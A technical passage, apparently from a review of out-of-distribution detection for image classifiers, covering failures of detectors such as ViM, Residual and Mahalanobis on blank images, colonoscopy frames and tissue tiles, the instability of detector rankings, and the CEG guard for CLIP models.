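| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
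| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, MSP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 42.5 |
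| ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, MSP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM | 0.0 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With both ConvNeXt models, ViM and Mahalanobis accept every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, while MSP accepts none. Tests on photographs do not show this weakness. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM does better than MSP on the NINCO photographs, accepting 41.5% of them compared with 47.2%.

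A black image may score as very typical because of how the scores are calculated. Over the training images, the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the mean of its own class averages exactly $d$, the number of features, because real photographs scatter around their class mean in every direction. A blank image has no content to cause such scatter. If its features land somewhere in the middle of the classes, its distance to the nearest class mean can be well below $d$, and it then scores as more typical than most photographs. Residual may also miss a blank image, since a feature vector close to the shifted origin cannot have a long remainder outside the principal subspace.

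These failures don't contradict ViM's success on Noise, because the networks are different. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested BiT-s, a 101-layer relative of ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. With that network, MSP fails eight of the 17 tests, while ViM and Mahalanobis pass all of them. Xia and Bouganis found the same order with ResNet-50. ViM's 0.31% therefore applies to only one type of network. With a ConvNeXt, ViM would probably accept the flat grey squares in Noise too.

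BiT-s is an exception. ViM, Mahalanobis and a variant called Relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 models. A score based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of an image's features with that of the class means, failed several tests on only seven models.

### Pass or fail

Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the test's images, and reporting the number of failed tests, which should be zero. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, MSP fails one of the 17 tests and ViM fails four.

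An average would hide a complete failure on one kind of image. A detector that accepted every black image and nothing else would have an average error rate of only 1/17, or 5.9%, even though it would accept every frame from a camera with its lens cap on. Averages make more sense for photographs, where some errors are unavoidable and no single kind of object matters to every user.

The 10% limit is a convention, and users can choose a stricter one. A result close to the limit is weak evidence that a detector passes or fails. For example, MSP with the pretrained ConvNeXt fails on horizontal stripes because it accepts 13.5% of them, but with 400 images the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 17%.

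A result of zero gives a tighter bound. If a detector's true error rate on some kind of image is $p$, the chance that it accepts none of 400 independent examples is $(1-p)^{400}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.0075$$

so zero errors in 400 images rule out a true rate above about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. This works for random noise or random stripes, where each image is a new draw. It doesn't work for the black test, because all 400 images are black and differ only in size and file format. The detector in effect sees one image 400 times, which is why every result for black and white in the table is either 0% or 100%.

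### Why test with black images

Such tests have practical value because cameras fail. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention malfunctions and blocked lenses as realistic sources of black, white or grey input. The tests are also easy to generate, and they avoid the disputes over labels that affect ImageNet-O, since a black square clearly contains no ImageNet object. A detector that fails one has a definite fault that its developers can look for.

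Passing is weaker evidence, because a detector that rejects a perfectly black image might still accept a very dark one. A covered lens often lets in some light, and the sensor adds noise, so the frame is rarely pure black. Detectors can also behave very differently on similar images. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, for example, ViM rejects 99.5% of images in a single random colour but accepts every shade of grey.

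These failures may also matter less in practice than they appear to in the table. An engineer can catch blank frames without the classifier by checking whether the pixel values vary. This check takes almost no computation and would remove ViM's worst failures with the pretrained ConvNeXt, but it works only for faults that someone has anticipated. It would not catch the on-off noise, and ViM accepts 41% of those images with the same network.

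A detector that passes every synthetic test can still fail on photographs. Mahalanobis with the pretrained ViT passes all 17 synthetic tests but accepts 98% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seal images as in-distribution.

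## Colonoscopy frames and colorectal tissue shown to an ImageNet classifier

Xia and Bouganis use two medical datasets in their experiments, both from the large bowel. Colonoscopy contains 12,312 video frames filmed inside patients, and Colorectal contains 5,000 microscope images of stained tissue from colorectal cancer samples. Unlike black squares or random pixels, these are real images, but they show nothing that an ImageNet classifier has a class for.

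The classifiers are trained on everyday objects and animals, not for medical use. The test therefore measures only whether a detector rejects images unlike the classifier's training data, not whether a network can diagnose polyps.

### Videos recorded for a "virtual biopsy"

The colonoscopy videos come from Mesejo, Pizarro and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-Aided Classification of Gastrointestinal Lesions in Regular Colonoscopy*. They wanted a computer to identify the type of a growth from video during the examination, so that doctors would not have to wait for a laboratory to examine a tissue sample. Their system distinguished three types:

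- adenomas, which can turn into cancer and should come out
- hyperplastic polyps, which doctors can generally leave in place
- serrated adenomas, which resemble hyperplastic polyps but can also lead to cancer

The dataset covers 76 lesions: 40 adenomas, 21 hyperplastic lesions and 15 serrated lesions. Doctors moved the camera slowly around each lesion so that software could reconstruct its 3D shape. They filmed each lesion under ordinary white light and again with narrow-band imaging, which uses only certain wavelengths of blue and green light. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs these wavelengths most strongly, so blood vessels look dark and the surface texture stands out.

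Xia and Bouganis downloaded the first ten narrow-band videos for each of the three lesion types and saved every frame as a separate image. The 30 videos average 410 frames each, or about 14 seconds at 30 frames per second. They used lesion type only to choose the videos, and it doesn't affect the scores because every frame counts as OOD.

They left out the white-light videos, which would have made a useful control because they show the same lesions in more familiar colours. Comparing the two would show how much of a detector's success depends on the lighting. The videos also have on-screen text, which Mesejo and colleagues masked before reconstructing the shapes. A detector might respond to that text as well as to the bowel.

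### How many images is a video worth?

Two consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and often look almost identical. Xia and Bouganis acknowledge that the frames are not independent but treat them as if they were. A standard formula gives a rough idea of what this costs. If $n$ images come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the images are worth about

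$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ describes how strongly acceptance of one frame predicts acceptance of another frame from the same video. At $\rho = 0$ every frame counts in full, and at $\rho = 1$ each video counts as a single image.

Suppose there are 30 videos of 300 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative, since the paper does not report the correlation. The 9,000 frames are then worth

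$$\frac{9{,}000}{1 + 299 \times 0.5} \approx 60$$

independent images. Using the real average of 410 frames still gives about 60, because for long videos the result approaches the number of videos divided by $\rho$. Longer videos add almost nothing, while more videos would help a great deal. With a correlation of 0.1, the real set would be worth about 290 images, and with 0.9 only 33.

This makes the results less precise. MSP accepts 26.52% of the Colonoscopy frames. The standard error of that figure would be 0.4 percentage points with 12,312 independent images, but it is 5.7 with 60. The spread between the five trained networks does not include this uncertainty, because all five processed the same frames. As with ImageNet-O, the gaps between detectors are somewhat more certain than the individual figures.

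Even the 30 videos may not be fully independent, because some lesions in the full dataset came from the same patient and the doctors used only two models of colonoscope. Mesejo and colleagues avoided near-identical frames by taking colour and texture from a single frame per lesion and testing their system on one lesion at a time, so their sample size was 76.

### Tissue from ten slides

In *Multi-class texture analysis in colorectal cancer histology*, Kather, Weis and colleagues (2016) aimed to provide a public benchmark for more than two kinds of tissue. Earlier programs for colorectal cancer slides had distinguished only tumour from stroma, the supporting tissue around it.

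The researchers took ten slides from a hospital archive in Mannheim. Pathologists routinely stain such slides with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour tissue purple and pink. The researchers marked areas of each tissue type and cut them into non-overlapping tiles of 150 × 150 pixels. Each tile shows a square of tissue 74 micrometres wide, roughly the width of a human hair.

The tiles fall into eight classes of 625 each: tumour epithelium, simple stroma, complex stroma (with scattered tumour or immune cells), immune cells, debris, normal glands, fat, and empty background. An eighth of the images therefore show no tissue, and another eighth show normal glands.

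The tiles are clustered too, with an average of 500 per slide. At a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only 20 independent images. The true correlation may be lower, because one slide can contain tissues that look very different, but even at 0.1 they would be equivalent to only about 100. Kather and colleagues reached 87.4% accuracy on the eight classes after splitting the tiles at random into training and test data. Tiles from one slide could end up in both groups, so the accuracy may be lower on slides from new patients.

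### Results on the two sets

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on the correct-only count, averaged over five networks. The ± figures are two standard deviations between networks.

| Detector | Colonoscopy, FPR@95 (%) | Colonoscopy, AUROC (%) | Colorectal, FPR@95 (%) | Colorectal, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 26.52 ± 6.2 | 95.75 | 30.28 ± 13.6 | 94.86 |
| Softmax entropy | 17.55 ± 4.6 | 96.87 | 23.43 ± 14.6 | 95.93 |
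| Energy | 14.19 ± 6.5 | 97.51 | 5.00 ± 6.5 | 99.07 |
| Feature norm | 82.24 ± 14.3 | 76.97 | 14.64 ± 13.9 | 97.28 |
| GradNorm | 42.85 ± 16.2 | 90.54 | 4.98 ± 7.2 | 98.98 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.70 ± 0.3 | 41.02 | 88.37 ± 8.1 | 57.88 |
| **Residual** | 99.64 ± 0.4 | 38.09 | 88.78 ± 10.1 | 53.93 |
| **ViM** | 44.55 ± 14.5 | 94.42 | 8.84 ± 10.2 | 98.04 |

Energy does well on both sets. On Colorectal, it is practically tied with GradNorm, and its lead over ViM is small compared with the variation between networks. On the all-ID count, Xia and Bouganis found that MSP accepts 50.88% of Colorectal images, while Energy accepts 9.87%.

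Some of the tiles that detectors wrongly accept may show blank glass rather than tissue, since 625 tiles in the set are empty. Energy accepts 5% of the set, or 250 tiles, so it must reject at least 375 of the empty ones. MSP accepts about 1,500 tiles, and without results for each tissue type there is no way to know whether these are mostly fat, mostly background or a mixture.

Residual does worse than chance on Colonoscopy. It accepts 99.64% of the frames at this threshold, while random scores would accept 95%. Its AUROC is 38.09%, which means that when a random colonoscopy frame is paired with a random correctly classified photograph, Residual rates the frame as more like a training image 62% of the time.

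Correlation between frames cannot explain this failure. Residual rejects an average of 44 of the 12,312 frames, about a tenth of an average video's frames, so it accepts almost every frame in nearly all of the 30 videos. If the videos were independent and a detector accepted all 30, we could be 95% confident that it would reject no more than 9.5% of similar videos.

### Foreign images with ordinary features

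Residual measures how far an image's features lie outside the main directions of the training data, not how much its meaning differs. An image can combine familiar features in a way that matches no class and still stay within those directions, so Residual can fail, as it does here, on images of the inside of a bowel, even though few images are further from ImageNet in meaning.

A toy example with two classes and three features shows how. The first two features lie along the main directions and, for simplicity, also serve as the two logits. The third lies outside the main directions. Negative values are possible because the method shifts the origin. The last row describes an image whose features are the average of the two photographs' features.

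| Image | Feature vector | Energy | Length of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of class A | (10, 0, 3) | 10.0 | 3 |
| Photograph of class B | (0, 10, −3) | 10.0 | 3 |
| Foreign image | (5, 5, 0) | 5.7 | 0 |

The foreign image belongs to neither class, and its Energy is correctly much lower. But the two remainders point in opposite directions and cancel, so Residual gives the foreign image a better score than it gives either photograph.

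The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any group of images. The average of their feature vectors has a remainder no longer than the average length of their remainders, and an Energy no higher than their average Energy, because remainder length and Energy are both convex functions of the feature vector. A bowel frame might produce such a mixture if its smooth pink folds, shiny highlights and dark lines each activated features that the network had learned from different kinds of photographs.

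*Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) adds a nearest-neighbour score to its comparison, and the results support part of this account. The score scales all feature vectors to the same length and measures the distance from a new image to its tenth-nearest neighbour among 12,500 training images. On Colonoscopy it reaches an AUROC of 94.80%, although it accepts 38.33% of the frames. On Colorectal it accepts only 2.85%, fewer than any detector in the table above. The frames' features therefore differ from those of the training photographs, mostly in their position within the main directions, which Residual ignores.

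Xia and Bouganis did not test the conjecture that bowel frames resemble a mixture of ordinary photographs. The Mahalanobis result fits this conjecture, because features in the middle of the classes can get a good Mahalanobis score, as may happen with blank images.

Weak activation is another possible cause, since it can leave a short remainder by itself, and it may also apply to blank images. On ResNet-50, a Colonoscopy frame has a lower feature norm than a correctly classified photograph in 77% of random pairs. A pure mixture wouldn't lower the norm this way, because ResNet-50's original features are never negative, so the norm of an average of feature vectors equals the average of their norms.

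Weak activation alone doesn't explain the failure either. Noise and Colorectal both activate the network more weakly than Colonoscopy does, with feature-norm AUROCs above 97%, yet Residual separates Noise well (91.31% AUROC) and is close to chance on Colorectal. The comparison is also indirect, because Residual shifts the vectors before measuring them, while the feature norm is computed on the unshifted vectors. Both causes may contribute, which someone with the trained networks could check by measuring the length of each shifted vector and its angle to the principal subspace.

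### The effect on ViM

ViM subtracts the scaled remainder from Energy, so a shorter remainder raises an image's score. In the toy example, the scaling constant $c$ is 10/3. Each photograph has a ViM score of $10 - \tfrac{10}{3} \times 3 = 0$, while the foreign image scores $5.7 - 0 = 5.7$. ViM therefore ranks the foreign image above both photographs, whereas Energy ranks it below them.

The real effect is less extreme but still large. ViM accepts 44.55% of the Colonoscopy frames, about 30 points more than Energy alone. AUROC drops by only about 3 points, from 97.51% with Energy to 94.42% with ViM, so most frames still score below most photographs. The additional accepted frames are mostly near the threshold, where the modest increase in score from a short remainder is enough to get a frame accepted.

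Residual is also a poor detector on Colorectal, but ViM accepts only 8.84% of the tiles. This is probably because Residual's scores there are close to uninformative on average, rather than biased towards accepting the foreign images, and Energy separates the tiles from ImageNet images so well that adding Residual's scores does little harm.

SIRC can use the same Residual score with much less risk. Combining it with softmax entropy raises the acceptance rate on Colonoscopy only from 17.55% to 18.10%. In SIRC's formula, an unusually short remainder can lower the second bracket only from about 1.05 to 1, which reduces a foreign image's penalty by no more than about 5%. In ViM, a short remainder can cancel a large deficit in Energy.

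### Other networks

Xia and Bouganis repeated the tests with other networks, including MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. The table gives FPR@95 in percent on the correct-only count. The first three rows are averages over five networks, and the last two each come from a single pretrained network that the researchers downloaded.

| Network | Training classes | Residual, Colorectal | Residual, Colonoscopy | Energy, Colonoscopy | ViM, Colonoscopy |
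|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 88.78 | 99.64 | 14.19 | 44.55 |
| MobileNetV2 | 200 | 99.38 | 99.68 | 10.64 | 50.41 |
| DenseNet-121 | 200 | 72.88 | 99.46 | 16.88 | 63.03 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 70.74 | 99.37 | 11.18 | 89.17 |
| BiT-s | 1,000 | 25.34 | 98.55 | 3.17 | 29.88 |

In all five rows, Residual accepts nearly every Colonoscopy frame and ViM does much worse than Energy. The failure is therefore not specific to ResNet-50, though all of these networks are convolutional and were tested on frames from the same 30 videos. On Colorectal, Residual's error rate ranges from 25% to 99%, so its failure there depends far more on the network.

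Xia and Bouganis noticed that Residual and Mahalanobis generally work much better on BiT-s. They suggest that its training may be responsible, because it kept the numbers inside the network at a stable scale without the usual method, batch normalisation. This is a guess, and BiT-s also differs in its depth and takes larger images. At the usual threshold, the two detectors' results on Colonoscopy hardly improve.

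The BiT-s results also show that a detector can be better than chance overall but worse than chance at the threshold used to reject images. Residual's AUROC on Colonoscopy is 67.60% with this network, so the frames usually have longer remainders than correctly classified photographs. But the threshold rejects only images with remainders longer than those of 95% of these photographs. It rejects just 1.45% of the frames, compared with 5% of the photographs. Most of the frames must have remainders somewhat longer than average but too short for the frames to be rejected.

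## Why detector rankings change from one test set to another

ViM is one of the best detectors on most of the unusual sets but one of the worst on colonoscopy frames. Other detectors also do badly on some sets. The table ranks four detectors by FPR@95 on five OOD sets, where 1 is the lowest error (ResNet-50, correct-only count, average of five networks).

| Detector | Textures | Noise | Colonoscopy | Colorectal | ImageNet-O |
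|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Energy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GradNorm | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ViM | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Every detector except MSP ranks first on at least one test set, and every detector except Energy ranks last on at least one. No detector beats another on all five sets. GradNorm's first place on Colorectal is really a tie with Energy.

Xia and Bouganis suggest that each detector is built on assumptions about how OOD images differ from ID ones, and that these hold only for some kinds of image. GradNorm, for instance, depends heavily on the feature norm, which is unusually low for noise and tissue tiles but much less so for ImageNet-O's photographs.

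### Averages over several sets

Researchers often pick an overall winner by averaging error rates across test sets, but the winner then depends on which sets they include. The table gives mean FPR@95 in percent for the same networks, with the lowest value in each row in bold.

| Sets in the average | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five sets above | 42.0 | 26.5 | 32.3 | **21.5** |
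| The same without Noise | 38.3 | **25.9** | 37.1 | 26.8 |
| Near-ImageNet-200, Caltech-45, OpenImage-O, iNaturalist | **44.8** | 46.3 | 59.6 | 59.0 |
| All nine sets | 43.3 | **35.3** | 44.4 | 38.1 |

ViM ranks first on the unusual sets, but MSP ranks first on the four sets of ordinary photographs. Leaving out Noise puts Energy ahead of ViM by less than a point. If the average weights every image in the five sets equally, instead of every set, ViM and Energy tie at about 21%, because Colonoscopy has the most images.

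Test sets with high error rates also dominate such averages. Colonoscopy and ImageNet-O account for 84% of the sum of ViM's error rates over the five sets. If ViM caught every texture it now misses, its average would fall by only 1.5 points.

The ranking also depends on the classifier. Averaged over all nine sets, ViM ranks second of the four detectors with ResNet-50, third with DenseNet-121 and last with MobileNetV2, where it accepts 52.0% of the images. Energy ranks first with all three networks.

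A ranking of detectors on a plainly trained ResNet-50 may not hold for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe. Krumpl and colleagues kept ResNet-50 and ImageNet-1K fixed and changed only the training recipe. Among models less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.19% accuracy), higher accuracy went with better OOD detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). SCALE and ReAct, which modify the network's activations before computing a score, declined noticeably on the most accurate models, while GRAM hardly changed.

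### Variation between training runs

Some of the differences between detectors may come from the random seed. The next table gives FPR@95 in percent on the all-ID count. The ± values are two standard deviations over the five networks in Xia and Bouganis's ensemble paper.

| OOD set | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 71.13 ± 15.6 | 38.43 ± 23.3 |
| Colonoscopy | 53.16 ± 9.0 | 28.66 ± 12.1 |
| Colorectal | 50.88 ± 11.9 | 9.87 ± 9.7 |
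| Textures | 60.49 ± 4.0 | 32.65 ± 2.8 |
| ImageNet-O | 80.96 ± 0.7 | 74.47 ± 1.3 |

The contrast is probably due to how varied the images are. ImageNet-O images show many different things, so a network's unusually bad results on some tend to be offset by better results on others. Tissue tiles resemble one another much more, as do many noise images, so a small shift in a network's features can move thousands of scores across the threshold together.

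Suppose two groups each train one ResNet-50 with the same recipe and test the Energy detector on it. If results follow a normal distribution, the two groups' results will differ on average by about 13 points on Noise and about 0.7 points on ImageNet-O. Averaging results over five networks still leaves a standard error of about 5 points on Noise.

Comparing two detectors on the same network reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because only some of that network's quirks affect both. On the correct-only count, GradNorm accepts 13.05% ± 31.9 of Noise. Error rates can't be negative, so a spread that wide is possible only if GradNorm accepted more than 28% of the images on at least one of the five networks. A team that had trained only that network would have reported more than twice the average error. ViM's lead on Noise is much more secure, since its spread there is only ±0.3.

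The 2022 paper *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* measures how often chance decides which detector ranks first. It ran 1,000 trials per detector, each splitting a dataset's classes into ID and OOD to simulate unknown classes. It then drew five trials for each detector, ranked the detectors by their average scores, and repeated this 10,000 times. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, every detector, including the softmax baseline, had more than a 15% chance of ranking first on AUPR. These trials varied the class split as well as the random seed, so they show more variation than retraining alone would.

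### Two toy datasets with opposite winners

Rankings would still differ between test sets even if more training runs made each ranking more precise. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using small images and a ResNet-34. One detector, ODIN, refines MSP by rescaling the logits and slightly altering each input. By AUROC, ODIN beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. No detector, including the researchers' own, beat any other on all 16 pairs.

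The amount of training data also changed the ranking. With a tenth of the ID images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 3 pairs, down from 12 with all of them. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. The classifier also had less data, which may be part of the explanation. The amount of data still mattered when both detectors were tuned on OOD images, as Mahalanobis then won on 11 pairs with all the data and 6 with a tenth of it.

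They built two toy datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals can occur without poor implementation. Each dataset has two ID classes, which a linear classifier separates perfectly. They compared MSP with a score based on the distance to the nearest training point.

In one dataset, the OOD points lie far from both classes and from the boundary between them. A linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from the boundary, so it is higher for every OOD point than for any ID point. MSP therefore has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance score has 100%. In the other dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where the classifier's confidence is low, and MSP reaches 100%. But a few outlying ID points lie there too, so the OOD points are close to ID data and the distance score has an AUROC of 32.5%.

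The ResNet-50 results include both patterns. MSP does far better than Mahalanobis on Colonoscopy but far worse on Noise, where Mahalanobis accepts only 20.45% of the images. The toy datasets show that neither score would be better everywhere, however carefully both were implemented. They can't show how common either pattern is, because the researchers designed them to produce these outcomes. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem, and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which detectors perform consistently.

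### An audit of 17 ID datasets

Rankings are no more stable for vision-language models. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, ran seven detectors on CLIP with 17 ID datasets, ranging from bird species to satellite images. The table gives FPR@95 in percent (all-ID count) for five of the detectors. MCM is a version of MSP for vision-language models, and NegLabel compares the image with extra names from WordNet.

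| ID dataset | MCM | MaxLogit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61 | 75 | 97 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 23 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 83 | 65 | 78 | 39 | 89 |
| Worst of all 17 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 89 |

The worst results for the other two detectors, MSP and GL-MCM, are 98% and 96%, so all seven exceed 80% on at least one ID dataset. Mahalanobis has an error rate that rounds to 0% on satellite images, but it does no better than random scores on ImageNet-1K.

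Contamination may inflate the error rates behind the 80% claim, as it does on ImageNet-O, because De la Jara and colleagues tested most of the ID datasets against one shared pool of OOD images and did not remove images of ID classes from it. On the five ID datasets with their own OOD sets, MaxLogit and GL-MCM stay below 80%, with highest error rates of 75% and 68%. Rankings still reverse among these five datasets, where MCM beats MaxLogit on ImageNet-1K but loses to it on CIFAR-100.

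The researchers also compared five of the detectors on three vision-language models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. They grouped the in-distribution data into 13 units, and in 7 of them the best detector changed with the model. On ImageNet-1K, for example, GL-MCM was best with CLIP and PE-Core, and MCM was best with SigLIP2.

### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain many of these reversals with two properties of an image's similarity to the class names. Let $\ell_c$ be the similarity between the image and the text "a photo of a" followed by the name of class $c$, and let $K$ be the number of classes. Then

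$$\text{level} = \max_c \ell_c \qquad\qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_c \ell_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \ell_c$$

An image's level is how strongly it matches its best class, and its sharpness is how far that class stands out from the average. Here are three invented images and three classes.

| Image | Similarities | Level | Sharpness | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.340 |
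| B | 0.20, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.340 |
| C | 0.32, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.361 |

MCM applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the largest probability. Image B's similarities are all 0.12 lower than image A's, and the softmax ignores a constant added to every class, so MCM can't tell A from B. MaxLogit, which is simply the level, separates those two but can't tell A from C. Since similarities vary little, MCM is close to a simple function of sharpness:

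$$\text{MCM} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\text{sharpness}}{K}$$

For image A this gives $0.333 + 0.007 = 0.340$.

All the classes in CUB-200 are birds. A photograph of a bird probably matches many of the names quite well, so its level is high but its sharpness is modest, like image A's. Most other photographs match none of the names and have a low level, like image B's. MaxLogit therefore accepts only 2% of the OOD images, while MCM accepts 23%. ImageNet-1K's names are much more varied, and an ID photograph usually matches one name clearly better than the rest, which favours MCM. The number of classes also has an effect of its own. When De la Jara and colleagues tested random subsets of the ImageNet classes, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the subsets grew.

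Energy does poorly with CLIP because the similarities are so close together that its score is nearly their average plus a constant. It therefore scores image C below image A, although C has the clearer match. Multiplying the similarities by 100 first, roughly as CLIP does for classification, would make the largest dominate the sum, and Energy would behave almost like MaxLogit. The 97% on ImageNet-1K is thus partly a result of the chosen scale and is little evidence of how Energy performs on a ResNet-50.

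### Does a combined score solve the problem?

If each detector misses something that another catches, combining them is an obvious remedy. The version of SIRC that combines softmax entropy with Residual would not come first on any of the five sets in the ranking table, but its average over all nine sets, 30.05%, is lower than that of any of the four detectors in the table.

De la Jara and colleagues propose a different rule, the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG). It takes an existing detector's score, a level score and a sharpness score, the last two of which also use parts of the image. It converts each into a percentile among ID images and keeps the lowest:

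$$G = \min(U_{\text{detector}},\; U_{\text{level}},\; U_{\text{sharpness}})$$

An image at the 60th percentile on the detector, the 70th on sharpness and the 1st on level gets a score of 1%, the lowest of the three, and is likely to fail. In ViM, however, a good score can make up for a bad one, which is what went wrong on the colonoscopy frames. Taking the minimum of Energy and Residual should avoid that particular mistake, but De la Jara and colleagues tested neither ResNet-50 nor colonoscopy frames.

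Taking the minimum of several scores means that each score can reject fewer images. A single score can reject the lowest 5% of ID images. If the three scores were independent, the guard could reject only the lowest 1.7% on each to keep 95% of ID images, because $(1-0.017)^3 \approx 0.95$. An OOD image that stands out on only one score, at the 3rd percentile, would then pass. Adding a score is worthwhile only if it catches enough OOD images to offset such misses. Consistent with this, MCM's average error rose from 42.6% to 54.1% when the researchers replaced level and sharpness with random numbers.

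With the real scores, MCM's average error fell to 30.5%. These averages cover five ID datasets, with ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST (handwritten digits) each counting for a third. With the guard in place, the gap between the best and worst of five detectors shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the choice of detector matters much less on average.

The choice of detector still matters on some ID datasets. When EuroSAT is the ID dataset, Energy with the guard accepts 24.1% of the OOD images, while MSP with the guard accepts 65.1%. Energy does better without the guard, accepting 16.8%. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and other renderings, all five detectors still accept 80% to 85% with the guard, although overlapping classes may account for part of this.

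Combined scores can also look better than they are when researchers fit them to OOD images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tested a series of fitted combinations and found that gains on the reported sets did not carry over to an OOD set left out of the fitting. Testing on new images from a set used for fitting does not reveal this problem, because a rule fitted to detect that set will usually detect its new images too. CEG uses no OOD images for fitting, but its designers developed it on smaller versions of the same five tasks.

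A fairer test is to move the guard to new models without changing its settings. MCM's average error then fell by 14.3 points on SigLIP2 and 8.6 on PE-Core, but it rose on five of the ten combinations of model and task. With PE-Core, the whole gain comes from MNIST, where the error fell from 37.5% to 9.5%, while the error on the ImageNet and CIFAR tasks rose by about 1 point on average.

A milder version of the guard, which gives the original detector two thirds of the weight, is safer. In 135 combinations of detector, model and task, the full guard made 55 worse, one of them by 16 points. The milder version made 14 worse, none by much more than 1 point, but its average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full guard. The researchers chose its weights after seeing where the full guard failed, so it may do worse on new tasks.

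## Detection when the classifier itself reads medical images

Every colonoscopy frame is OOD for a classifier of everyday objects, but most are ID for a classifier trained on colonoscopy. The images that the colonoscopy classifier should reject may come from the same examination, a second after an ID frame, when the water jet starts or the camera touches the bowel wall. These images share most of their colours and textures with the training data, so a detector has far fewer differences to use.

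### What a polyp classifier encounters

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on images from its own endoscopes to tell three types of polyp apart. The table sorts some of the inputs the classifier is likely to receive.

| Input | Kind of change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same polyp types at another hospital or through another endoscope | covariate shift | the three labels still apply |
| A slightly blurred polyp, or one next to an instrument | covariate shift | a doctor could still name the type |
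| A frame hidden by blur or stool | near OOD | no polyp is visible, but the setting is familiar |
| A fold, a bubble or an instrument on its own | near OOD | it may resemble a polyp, but no label applies |
| A rare lesion outside the three types | near OOD | it looks like a polyp, but every possible answer is wrong |
| The examination room, before the doctor inserts the endoscope | far OOD | nothing in the picture resembles the training data |

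Covariate shift can be large in endoscopy. According to *Gastrointestinal endoscopic image style transfer using EndoStyle* (2026), contrast, white balance, light intensity, lens distortion and the shape of the picture on the screen all vary with the equipment and its settings. Near-OOD frames are also common. Ghatwary, Chavarrias Solano and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-center analysis of deep learning methods for video polyp detection*, mention blur from faeces, bubbles and water jets, which a system can mistake for abnormal tissue.

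The sorting depends on the class list. If the hospital added a fourth class, "no polyp", a fold or a bubble would be ID.

### Treating disease as out-of-distribution

Two gastrointestinal studies instead treat healthy tissue as ID and any abnormality as OOD. This split is attractive because healthy images are plentiful, while nobody can collect examples of every rare disease. Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues propose a new detector score in *NCDD* (2024), and in *TTA-OOD* (2024) they try to improve existing scores by altering the image first.

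Both studies use Kvasirv2, a set of 8,000 endoscopy images in eight classes. Three classes show healthy landmarks: the Z-line (where the gullet meets the stomach), the pylorus (the stomach's exit) and the cecum (the start of the large bowel). The networks train on 2,400 landmark images and are tested on the other 600, along with 5,000 OOD images from the remaining five classes. The OOD images show inflamed gullets, polyps, ulcerative colitis, and dyed tissue during or after polyp removal.

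The new score, the nearest-centroid distance deficit (NCDD), takes four steps:

1. Average the feature vectors of each healthy class in the training data, which gives one centroid $\mu_c$ per class.
2. Measure the distance $D_c = \lVert z - \mu_c \rVert_2$ from a new image's features to every centroid.
3. Separate the distance to the nearest centroid, $D_n$, from the distances to all the others.
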